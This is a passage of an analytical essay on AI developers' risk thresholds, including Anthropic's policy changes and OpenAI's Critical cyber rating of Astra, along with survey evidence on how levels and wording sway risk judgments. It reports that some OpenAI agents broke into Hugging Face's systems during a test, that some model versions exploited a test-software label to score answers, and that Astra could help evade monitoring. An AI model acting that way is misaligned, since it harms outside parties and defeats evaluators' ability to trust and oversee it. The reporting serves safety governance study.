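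Before 14 May, the only insiders the ASL-3 security standard excluded from the threats it covered were highly sophisticated ones working under a state's control. Afterwards, according to Anthropic, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic thus narrowed the standard eight days before announcing that it had met it. It may have done so to launch on time, or to write down what staff already meant. Holden Karnofsky, who later led a rewrite of the policy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that colleagues disagreed about whether the standard covered employees with authorised access.

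A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had.

### The zone of ambiguity

Nine months later, Anthropic still didn't have compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its models pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but those tests aren't enough to show that it is high. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

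The earlier formula for measurement error shows how wide this zone can be. Suppose a company will treat a model as below a threshold only if the company is 95% sure it is, and governments will act only if they are 95% sure the model is above it. If errors are normally distributed and nobody has other information, the zone where neither is sure enough runs from 1.64 standard errors below the threshold to 1.64 above it, a width of about 3.3 standard errors. If the company's models improved by one standard error every four months, they would spend about 13 months in the zone, or half that if the tests had half the error.

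A precautionary rule gives every model in this zone the same label, although the chance that a model is over the threshold ranges from 5% at one edge to 95% at the other. The label protects people while the uncertainty lasts, but they can learn little from it about where in that range a model falls.

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a capability threshold, the company could use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. But it found that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case". Karnofsky concludes that it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would cross early enough to prevent significant risk, but late enough that a call for global action had a realistic chance.

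### When a crossing costs too much

Anthropic could meet the ASL-3 requirements. Its next thresholds were CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and AI R&D-5, for models that could dramatically speed up AI development. Karnofsky reports, however, that people generally took these thresholds to require protection against state-backed thieves. RAND, a research organisation, describes its strictest standard for such protection as "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thinks the company could then have complied only by pausing development, potentially for years, or by restricting its models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

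Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have badly damaged the company, with little visible benefit to the public while competitors carried on.

Of the four explanations, only incentives would create pressure towards one particular answer. Karnofsky's account is evidence that this pressure existed, but it doesn't show that the pressure changed a decision, and Karnofsky doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. Karnofsky had also been pushing for a new policy since February 2025, which was a reason to stress the old one's faults. But it is awkward for an employee to admit that commercial consequences put pressure on their company's risk assessments, which makes the account more believable.

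The obvious case to check for bias is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic admitted that this was getting harder to rule out, and under its own rule, a model it could not rule out counted as having crossed. But a crossing would have required little more of Anthropic. It already had the required ASL-3 security, and its voluntary sabotage report covered much the same ground as the written case it would have had to produce. If an incentive influenced the decision, it was more likely the wish to avoid appearing a step closer to AI R&D-5.

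Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, list the main changes:

- Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause if it can't keep risks acceptable.
- Protection against state-level theft is now a recommendation to the whole industry.
- The policy specifies safeguards only for the next level of capability.
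- Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger and explain why the company decided to proceed.

Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. Karnofsky expects Risk Reports to be more honest because an unwelcome conclusion does not bring a drastic penalty.

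Williams and Freund, who write for themselves and not for GovAI, at first disliked the change but came to see it more positively. They think it is better to admit real constraints than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. They note that the promise had always been conditional, since a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. But they think dropping the promise makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They object that Anthropic still mostly sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions.

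Removing a burdensome trigger reduces the pressure to bargain over whether a model has crossed the threshold, but nobody is then obliged to stop if a Risk Report finds an unacceptable danger. The ASL-3 requirement suggests a way to avoid both problems. Karnofsky believes it made Anthropic's models harder to misuse than they would otherwise have been, because it was ambitious and the company could meet it.

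### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's decision about its model Astra involved the top of its scale. The dates below come from the company's own posts.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability |
| 7 August | Announced this, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
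| 28 August | Restarted a large training run it had held back |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The August conclusion rested on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the additional evidence OpenAI had by September. Staff asked Astra to break into a widely used browser, supervising it for safety but giving it no technical help. It found previously unknown flaws and built a working attack in 29 hours. Experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

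The case for rating Astra Critical was still open to dispute. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's results may differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach Critical if it can attack "many" hardened critical systems, and a browser and an operating system are arguably not many. It can also reach Critical if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

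A committee biased toward the middle of the scale, or toward the predecessor's level of High, could therefore have made a reasonable argument for staying there. OpenAI chose the top level instead. This is one of the few observations that count directly against both biases, though it covers only one decision.

A wish to avoid delay doesn't explain the August announcement, because most of the delay was still to come. It could have affected the timing of the September announcement. By then OpenAI had restarted the large training run and judged its safeguards ready, so the formal designation caused no further delay. OpenAI might also have wanted to look careful or to advertise a powerful model. But the change from "cannot rule out" to "meets" is also what one would expect after three weeks of gathering evidence.

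OpenAI seems to have taken one action because of the threshold alone. Earlier in the summer, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI responded by requiring monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol were trained or evaluated with tools. After the finding of 7 August, OpenAI says it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, so the incident alone doesn't explain an extra rule that applied only to Astra. OpenAI put the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored.

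The two-week pause is weaker evidence that the trigger worked. OpenAI's August post gave both the incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September, though, OpenAI said the pause followed the incident and was meant to secure the training systems.

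Press reports dropped the precautionary wording. On 18 August OpenAI was still saying that Astra "may" have reached Critical, but Fortune reported that day that the company had determined the model presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Earlier, in December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* said the company was planning as though each new model could reach High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) presented this planning assumption as a forecast.

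### A High label that depends on how refusals count

In the same system card, OpenAI rates Astra High for biology and chemistry, again as a precaution. OpenAI ran four tests of whether the model could help a novice, each with a warning score based on how well human experts did. Astra refused many questions, which can make it seem less capable than it is, so OpenAI also calculated Astra's score on each test counting every refusal as correct.

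| Test | Warning score | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two warning scores on the raw results and three after the adjustment. OpenAI is considering retiring the last two tests in the table because models may now do too well on them for the results to be informative. Without those two, Astra is above the warning score on one test and below it on the other. The company still treated Astra as High, but noted that laboratory studies might eventually change this.

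Astra's predecessors were already under High safeguards for biology, so anchoring on that level could have helped keep the label in place. A precautionary rule would have led to the same result, because mixed test results can't rule the capability out. Fear of blame could also explain it, and probably helped keep the American terror alert from falling to its lowest levels. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lowered a precautionary level in any of the cases described here, but their models were also becoming more capable, which is a good reason not to lower one.

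### A threshold met on expectation, and an early warning

On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Under its policy, either observed or expected acceleration is enough to meet the threshold.

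The November statement doesn't explain why Anthropic reached this view when it did. If Karnofsky is right about incentives, companies should declare crossings more readily when doing so is less burdensome. Williams and Freund say that under version 3.0 of the policy, crossing this threshold commits Anthropic only to pursuing the relevant goals in its own Frontier Safety Roadmap. The statement fits Karnofsky's prediction, but it would also make sense if research had really sped up, or because a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose what it expects. A single statement isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

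Developers have treated thresholds as crossed for three different reasons. OpenAI said Astra had crossed one because of what the model did in tests. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as having crossed one because it couldn't rule that out. In November, Anthropic declared a threshold crossed because of what it expected to happen. A reader who sees only that a company has "met" a threshold can't tell which reason applies.

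In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "alert threshold" set below the critical capability level for help with cyberattacks, but had not reached the critical level itself. The company responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. The alert threshold works like an engineer's guard band, and it lets readers see that a model is close to the critical level, which OpenAI's two named levels can't show. It also creates an in-between class, which might attract a committee that wants to avoid reporting either a clean result or a full crossing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is equally consistent with that bias and with an accurate reading of the tests.

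### Looking for the biases across decisions

| Decision | Level before | Level after | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons | Below CBRN-3 | Treated as above | Could not rule it out |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research | Below AI R&D-4 | Below | Judged not to have crossed, though harder to rule out |
| GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity | High | Critical | Tests and expert assessments |
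| GPT-6 Astra, biology and chemistry | High | High | Precaution |
| Anthropic's AI-acceleration threshold | Not declared met | Met | Expected progress |

The level changed in three of these five decisions, so they don't show that developers tend to keep the level of an earlier model. But this section includes these decisions because they were notable, and decisions are notable when they change the level. A fair count would include every routine release, most of which probably left the level unchanged.

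There is no clear preference for the middle level either. OpenAI's older scheme has three classes, and GPT-6 Astra was placed in all three: Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement. The actions look more like compromises. OpenAI released Astra but restricted its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. This matches the earlier prediction that a committee might rate a model Critical and then look for a way to release it with safeguards. But OpenAI's framework also permits such a release, so the release doesn't establish whether a bias toward the middle influenced anyone.

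If models' scores clustered just under a threshold, that would suggest developers adjust tests or models to stay below it. Detecting such a cluster would require one comparable score for each of many models, but companies make holistic findings instead. Astra's scores on individual tests were mostly far from the threshold. Its nearest miss in biology was on a test of predicting which virus shells would assemble properly, where it scored 0.528 against a warning score of 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529, so nothing suggests that OpenAI held Astra back.

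Each of these observations could be explained without a bias in judgment. That isn't evidence that the committees are unbiased, because there were only five decisions and most of the deliberations are unpublished. OpenAI, for example, publishes a summary of its internal Safeguards Report, but not what each member of the Safety Advisory Group thought before seeing a proposed level, which is where anchoring would be easiest to detect.

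### Definitions and tests that changed

Anthropic changed its thresholds and duties several times as its models improved.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six | Looser |
| March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Stricter |
| May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Looser |
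| February 2026 | Replaced two AI research thresholds with one | Higher threshold |
| April 2026 | Specified that AI must double the pace of progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Probably a higher threshold than the other reading |
| May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |

Anthropic gave reasons for most of these changes. It said it lengthened the evaluation interval to avoid rushed testing, after finishing one round three days late, and it described the April wording as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy.

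The February change deserves the most suspicion. Anthropic had just said that it was struggling to rule out AI R&D-4, and its new threshold was close to the old AI R&D-5, so the change removed the threshold its models were approaching. Anthropic had an incentive to do this, but it might also have learned that automating an entry-level researcher's job was a poor measure of danger. In either case, nearing the threshold would have prompted the company to think harder about the definition. A developer could make such changes easier to trust by applying the old definition to its current models one last time and publishing the result.

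OpenAI did something close to this with its biology tests. Before Astra, it had used three tests as signs of Critical capability. It retired two of them and added three new ones, but still reported Astra's scores on the retired pair. Astra scored 0% on one, where the warning score was 30%, and 11% on the other, where the warning score was 90%. These scores were so low that OpenAI didn't need to drop the tests to keep Astra below Critical. It had better reasons for dropping them. For example, some versions of the model had used a label in one test's software to work out how many answers were correct.

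The new tests leave plenty of room for judgment, since OpenAI says that warning scores for them are difficult to set and that its choices are preliminary. It relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts for three of the tests. However, OpenAI did not change the definition of Critical cyber capability while Astra crossed it. It promised on 18 August to revise the framework, but made the September designation under the existing text.

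### What governments did with the levels

Governments have adopted the idea of safety frameworks more visibly than they have acted on any particular risk level. Anthropic credits voluntary policies like its own with helping to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that lawmakers had not come close to requiring ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain conditions. Anthropic also said that safety discussions had not yet made meaningful progress at the US federal level.

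OpenAI gave the White House advance notice about Astra, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model before its release. The institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. This is a serious concern, but OpenAI's scale has no separate level for it.

*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that lawmakers in Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed that their AI systems were involved in security incidents. A legislator who heard that month that Astra might be Critical had probably also heard about these incidents, so it is hard to tell whether the level itself persuaded anyone.

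## Studies of people judging AI risk

An experiment could measure how much an AI model's risk level sways the people who read it, by giving people the same evidence about a model with different sets of levels and comparing their decisions. The public record can't show this. No such experiment is known, although a small or recent one could easily have been missed. This is the largest gap in the evidence on AI risk levels. The nearest substitutes are surveys that asked about AI in different ways and studies of how people use summaries of AI systems.

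### Percentages, odds and answer options

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate short-term predictions, put it at 1%.

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then answered by filling in the X in "1 in X".

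| How people answered | Median chance of extinction by 2100 | Median chance of extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 2%, or 1 in 50 |
| "1 in X", after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The second estimate for AI, 1 in 30 million, is 600,000 times smaller than the first, 2%. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, a 2% risk is about 0.03% a year, which falls between the 0.01% and 0.1% thresholds in the invented scale above. The second estimate, spread the same way, is more than 200,000 times too small to reach the lowest threshold.

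The institute changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so it's impossible to tell from its surveys which change mattered. The examples may have acted as anchors, but the format can also shift answers by itself. In three experiments on other unlikely hazards, people's estimates depended strongly on whether they answered as "1 in x" or "x in 100,000", and seeing comparison risks did not reduce the difference. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested separating the two causes by giving some people the rare examples as percentages and others odds with only common examples, such as a die landing on five.

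Another commenter had argued that some people want to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" and choose whatever number seems to express that, which might be 1% in percentages and one in a million in odds. If so, their opinions are more stable than their numbers, and a verbal level such as "very unlikely" might record those opinions better, at least in surveys of people who rarely think in probabilities.

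An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but thought it had probably affected the tournament less, because most of the experts already had views on the risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that an effect a thousand times smaller would still make an enormous difference to risk estimates. Nobody seems to have settled the question by giving both formats to experts.

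Some surveys offer a list of ranges instead. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, who argues that advanced AI could kill everyone. They asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, from "Under 5%" to "Above 95%". Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, the median answer beforehand was the middle range, 40% to 60%. In an earlier survey, AI researchers who could write any number gave a median of 5%.

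People weren't choosing ranges at random, since 61% chose the same range after the talk as before, compared with the 14% that random answers would produce. But their answers before the talk were close to the random result overall. The midpoints of the chosen ranges averaged 50.5%, compared with 50% for random choices, and 57% of people chose 40% or higher, the same share as random choices would give. A mix of worried and sceptical people could have produced these earlier figures without any influence from the ranges. Kestin and Soares list the ranges as one of several possible reasons for the gap between the audience and the researchers, along with the kind of person who attends such a talk and the assumption that companies would be unimpeded.

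The ranges hid differences at the low end. Someone who believed the risk was 4% and someone who believed it was 1 in 30 million both had to choose "Under 5%", which Kestin and Soares counted as 2.5%. A researcher could test whether the ranges also changed people's answers by giving half of an audience this list and the other half a list that splits "Under 5%" into three ranges.

### How wording changed researchers' forecasts

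AI researchers' answers also depend on how the question is worded. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The forecasts are now three years old, but the survey is still useful because the wording of its questions varied at random.

Grace and colleagues asked half the researchers for the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. They gave the other half fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probability by each date. For AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the date with a 50% chance was 17 years away when the question fixed the probabilities and 34 years away when it fixed the dates. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 had found a difference in the same direction. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is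 more accurate, so they gave both equal weight in their combined forecast, which put the 50% date at 2047.

When respondents were asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, their combined forecast was 2116. The two questions seem to describe nearly the same event, but this comparison is less clean. Unlike the question about tasks, the question about occupations came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and did not include an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

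Wording affected estimates of danger too. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, and the median was 5%. They asked another 661 for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely of the two. The averages were 16.2% and 19.4%, a gap that chance would rarely produce in samples this large. Naming a specific cause may have helped people imagine it, as in the fault-tree experiment. A framework that lists "loss of control" as a separate risk, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does, might have the same effect on its readers.

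These effects are far smaller than the one among college graduates. Grace and colleagues mention that result as an extreme case, and suggest that their own participants' expertise and training in numbers might have protected them from an effect that large.

A later survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI would be able to have experiences such as seeing or feeling pain. Median forecasts did not differ significantly between the version of the question that fixed the dates and the version that fixed the probabilities. The topic was different, and people who had to name a year could not answer "never", so this doesn't overturn the earlier finding. But it does show that researchers can't assume one correction for question format fits every survey. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the Grace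 survey, repeated it in 2024, but its *FAQ* described the results as still to come.

### Forecasts on scales with levels

Forecasters already use graded levels to describe AI's future. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public how much AI would affect society by 2040. The panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by importance. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and Levels 8, 9 and 10 are technologies of the century, the millennium and the epoch. Experts on average gave Level 8 a 35% chance, Level 9 a 24% chance and Level 10 an 11% chance, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

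Everyone used the same scale, so the survey can't show whether its levels influenced the forecasts. It does show that the choice of summary can make a change look larger or smaller. Over nine months, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, which sounds minor, while the share who thought Level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, which sounds like a major shift in opinion. Both figures can be right, because an expert who goes from giving Level 7 a 34% chance and Level 8 a 33% chance to the reverse has hardly changed their forecast but now rates Level 8 most likely.

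The average also counts a move from Level 7 to Level 8 the same as a move from Level 9 to Level 10, although the names suggest that the steps get far larger towards the top. The flood experiment revealed this problem too.

Readers can also mistake what a forecast about levels measures. In an earlier round, the panel considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that the question had instead asked what share of the panel would eventually say that each scenario matched reality best. An answer of 23% could mean a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone would recognise it, or that progress was certain to be mixed and 23% of the panel would call it rapid. The institute has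 since corrected the wording of its report.

### Short cards and full reports

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, studied something closer to how people use evaluation reports. They designed a card that summarises an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks, safeguards and data. A blue-to-red bar in one corner shows the system's risk level under the EU AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable.

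The researchers tested the card on 235 people in the United States. Each person wrote two emails recommending an AI system or advising against it, one after reading a card and the other after reading a longer report. One email was about an imaginary supermarket checkout that recognises faces, and the other was about an imaginary car park camera that reads number plates. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which format the writer had read.

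| Group | People | Email score with report | Email score with card | Time with report | Time with card | Preferred card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 65 | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 65 | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| General public | 105 | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

The card raised scores by about one standard deviation, a large effect, and people also finished sooner. Some of the gain may come from how the emails were scored, because top marks required varied arguments on topics such as risks, data, benefits and safeguards, and the card set these out under separate headings.

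The study can't isolate the effect of the risk level, because the card also differed from the report in length, wording and layout. Bogucka and colleagues measured how well people argued, and treated people's choice to recommend or reject a system as a factor that might affect the quality of the email, not as a result. Comparing the high-risk checkout with the limited-risk car park camera wouldn't isolate the effect either, because people could have many other reasons to prefer one. To test the EU label, researchers could show people the same system on otherwise identical cards marked "high", "limited" or with no level, and count how many people rejected it with each card.

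In the focus groups that helped design the card, a compliance expert asked for the risk level and an explanation of how it was decided, while a developer suggested a star rating. In the later test, some people found the card too simple for a complex decision, and one developer suspected that it left something out.

Policy readers seem to have similar worries about single scores. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people, including technical evaluators, AI engineers and people who work on policy, while building a public tool for comparing AI test results. Ten of them, apparently including five from policy, raised or discussed the loss of detail when a test is reduced to one number. For example, a mathematics score can combine strong algebra with weak geometry, and a safety score can combine several kinds of risk. The tool lets readers trace each score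 to the part of the test and the scoring method behind it, and has separate views for researchers and policy readers.

Interviews can show what people say they need, but not whether a level would bias them. For 98.2% of the model-test pairs the tool covers, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% limit about half the time. For a model near a threshold, the choice of tester could therefore decide the level before any reader saw it.

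### Language models as readers

An official might also ask a language model to summarise or grade an evaluation report, and the model could be biased too. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes a way to test how presentation affects such models. The models play a choice game in which they see the same two options as plain lines, a bulleted list, a table, structured data or a block of code. The test also varies the instructions and their tone. Because the options stay the same, a consistent change in a model's choices would have to come from the presentation.

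A researcher could use the same method with an evaluation report, although a report is very different from a game with two options. They would give a model the same report hundreds of times, randomly changing the number of levels, the level assigned to the previous model or the label proposed by staff, and ask it to estimate the risk. If each run started afresh, earlier versions of the report couldn't affect the model's answer, as they could a person's. But a thousand runs of one model are more like repeated answers from one person than answers from a thousand people. The results might not hold for the next version of the model, and they couldn't replace a test on human readers.

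### The missing experiment

AI governance lacks an experiment in which policy staff and AI safety researchers read an invented evaluation report with the same test scores, margins of error and description of the safeguards. The researcher would randomly give each person one of four versions. Three would list different sets of levels, all with the same definition of High, and the fourth would describe the capability in that definition without mentioning levels.

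The table shows what partition dependence predicts when people estimate the chance that the developer's next model will reach High or above. It uses the earlier formula, with an evidence-based probability of 10% and a λ of 0.7.

| Version | Levels | Share of classes at High or above | Predicted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levels | None, so people think of yes and no | 1/2 | 22% |
| Two levels | Below High, High | 1/2 | 22% |
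| Three levels | Below High, High, Critical | 2/3 | 27% |
| Five levels | Low, Moderate, Elevated, High, Critical | 2/5 | 19% |

The estimate should be highest with three levels and lowest with five, because the extra levels are all below High. If a longer scale simply made people more worried, the estimate would instead be highest with five.

To meet the earlier standard for showing a bias, a study should tell participants that the researcher chose the scale at random and that no level triggers an action. It should also ask everyone for probabilities in the same format, since the survey of college graduates suggests that a change of format could outweigh any effect of the levels.

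The researcher would measure five outcomes:

- the estimated chance that the next model reaches High or above
- a rating of how dangerous the current model is, from 0 to 100
- how much more dangerous it seems than a slightly weaker model on the other side of a threshold
- the choice between releasing it, releasing it with safeguards and halting development
- the division of 100 days of testing among several risks

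The researcher should name the first of the five outcomes as the main one before collecting data. Otherwise, it would be easy to find one that happened to show an effect.

The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For two groups of equal size,

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where n is the number of people in each group and d is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, n is 2 × 7.84 / 0.09, or about 175 people in each group.

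If people's estimates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would be 6 points. The predicted gap between three and five levels is 8 points, so 175 people in each group would be enough to detect it. The predicted gap between two and three levels is only 5 points, so detecting it would take about 250 people in each group.

Testing all four versions would take 700 policy staff and 700 safety researchers, and it is hard to recruit that many. The two professions are worth studying separately because partition dependence is weaker among people who know more about a subject. A researcher with less money could drop two versions and compare three levels with five, which would take 350 people from each profession. Asking each person to judge several reports would also reduce the number needed. If each person judged six, and the correlation between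 one person's answers was 0.4, about 88 people in each group would give the same precision as 175 who each judged one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel would be a convenient place to start. In 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters answered its question about AI's impact a second time. Split into two groups of 132, they would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.34 standard deviations. However, many panel members work on neither policy nor safety.

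Finding no difference would also be useful. If two groups of 175 gave the same average, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.21 to 0.21 standard deviations. With the same spread of estimates, an effect larger than about 4 percentage points would be unlikely, but a smaller one would remain possible.

Even a clear result from individuals who read one report in a single sitting might not apply to a safety committee, which can spend weeks discussing a model. A researcher could study committees directly, but each committee would count as one observation, so comparing two versions of the scale with 175 five-person committees for each would take 1,750 people.

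## Presentation formats that have been tested, and a layout for AI evaluation reports

Until somebody runs that experiment, advice on writing evaluation reports has to come from trials of other kinds of report. The most useful trials are from climate science and intelligence, where experts also describe uncertain events to officials who must act.

Vague wording has misled such officials before. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the Chiefs told President Kennedy in a report only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author meant this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

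### Ranges beside words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses seven phrases with fixed meanings. For example, "likely" means a probability above 66%, and "very likely" means one above 90%. The definitions usually appear in a separate table.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a trial that put the definitions into the sentences. Almost 11,000 people, answering in 17 languages, read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability the writers meant. They were randomly assigned to see either the sentences as printed, along with the table, or sentences with the range beside each phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

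Without the ranges, people in every country gave answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most thought "very likely" meant around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27% of people understood the phrases as intended without the ranges, and 40% with them. The ranges doubled the share who understood the most extreme phrases as intended, and made interpretations more alike across languages.

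Even 40% is low for people who had the definition in front of them. Budescu told Verma and colleagues that some people may have mixed in their own views about the climate, although the instructions asked them not to. The 27% is only about five percentage points better than chance, since someone who picked numbers between 0 and 100 at random would match the IPCC's ranges about 22% of the time if the four phrases in the trial came up equally often.

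A later experiment used NATO's probability scale, on which "unlikely" means 10% to 40% and "likely" means 60% to 90%. About 1,200 Canadians and Americans read an invented intelligence forecast about the fate of 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave the probability as a phrase, a range or both, and people estimated the probability the analyst had in mind. The table shows how many estimates fell inside the intended range in each trial.

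| Trial | Phrase only | Phrase and range | Range only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate reports | 27% | 40% | Not tested |
| Intelligence forecast | 40% | 69% | 69% |

The two rows aren't directly comparable, because NATO's ranges are wider on average and therefore easier to hit by chance. But showing the ranges clearly helped in both trials. In the intelligence trial, people who saw only the phrase typically answered close to 50% whether the phrase was "likely" or "unlikely", and many of them therefore learned almost nothing from the forecast.

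A glossary helped less than a range in the sentence. People could look at NATO's scale again just before they answered. Those who saw only the phrase did better if they looked, but still did worse than people who saw the range in the sentence. This matters for AI because a developer usually defines "High" in its framework, while most readers see the word in an evaluation report or a headline.

In the intelligence trial, adding the phrase to the range did not help. In a study of cancer treatment, people overestimated the risk of side effects when they read "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated it far more when the word "common" came with the number. A developer therefore has little reason to attach a word to an estimate unless a rule depends on that word.

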